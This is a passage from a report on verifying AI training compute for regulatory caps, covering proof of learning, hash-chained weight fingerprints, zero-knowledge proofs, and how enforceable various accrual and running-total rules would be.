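*SciCheck* reports that later researchers found a way to fool early versions of proof of learning, by constructing a false record that passed the check with less computing than honest training would take. Proof of learning was also meant to catch people who had done less computing than they claimed, while a developer under a compute cap has reason to declare less than it did. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a developer should pass only if it reports its true training data, however much compute it is willing to use for deception.

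*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the largest test described here, from September 2026. Liu and Sharma built software that calculates a fingerprint of the weights after every update and adds it to a signed chain, in which each entry depends on the one before. The software also repeats a small, randomly chosen share of updates during training, so the developer doesn't have to store a full checkpoint for each check.

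Liu and Sharma trained language models with about 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of updates checked, training the 2-billion-parameter model on two chips took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The software detected added, removed and substituted training data almost every time, once there was enough of it to matter for poisoning a model. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a small model without changing its fingerprint, and the software caught every meaningful change. An older statistical test by Choi and colleagues was reasonably fast but did not reliably detect added data. That is a serious weakness for enforcing a compute cap, because inspectors are looking for undeclared extra training.

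Checking a random 1% of updates can be enough to detect a false record. If a record contains k false updates and the inspector repeats each update with probability 1%, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^k. That is 37% for 100 false updates and 0.7% for 500. Random checks are much worse at finding a single large false step, so it makes sense to check the biggest weight changes as well.

At 1.19 times the usual duration, a 95-day frontier run would take 113 days, and the extra 18 days could push it into another compliance period. The overhead might be quite different on tens of thousands of chips. The method assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the checking software, which runs on the developer's own machines, and that the inspector has the true starting state. If a run begins from a checkpoint, the inspector therefore also needs a reliable record of the earlier training.

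The chain establishes the order of the updates. To link that order to dates, a regulator could collect the latest entry at the end of every period. Even then, a perfect chain for one run is no evidence that the developer wasn't training another model elsewhere, so searching for hidden compute is still necessary.

### Proofs without re-running

With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove a statement about its training without revealing the weights or data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove every update and can combine the results into one certificate for the whole run. In principle, this would give an inspector an exact count of the declared updates.

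Liu and Sharma consider methods for proving training updates usually too slow to be practical. They cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving one update of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 11 hours. Charles and colleagues estimated that the update itself takes 26 seconds.

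Other proofs cover only the finished model, so the computation they require need not grow with the number of training steps, but they also can't show how many steps there were or when they happened. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, lets a developer prove that a committed set of weights achieves a claimed score on chosen text. Such a proof would be more useful for checking compliance with the limit on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed, since an inspector could confirm a model's loss without seeing its weights.

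### Which rules an inspector could check now

| Rule | Records that exist today | What a regulator would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Accrual | Dated chip-hours in company logs and cloud bills | Entries that close at the end of each period; an outside audit; a search for hidden compute |
| Start-date | The first logged job and the first saved checkpoint | A test that the initial weights are random, or a record of the checkpoint they came from; a check of the final total |
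| Completion-date | The last saved checkpoint and the release date | A legal definition of the end, since no record can show that training will never resume |
| Running-total | Chip-hours for each job | The model and starting checkpoint for each job, with hashes; compute records for every ancestor |

Accrual is the closest to being enforceable, at least for developers that rent their chips. It relies on the kind of information companies already collect for billing and planning, and an inspector can apply it without knowing how any two models are related. The remaining work is mostly auditing, which is still a lot of work because nobody has shown that an auditor can find all of a determined company's hidden compute.

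The running-total rule would be fairly easy to apply to models that begin training after the law takes effect, since the developer could log every run's starting checkpoint. Applying it to older models would be harder, because records of their early training may be incomplete and some of that training may have happened at another company. A regulator could ask every developer to submit hashes of its existing checkpoints on the day the cap begins. This would stop a developer from later presenting a new checkpoint as an old one, though the hashes would not show how much compute went into the existing checkpoints.
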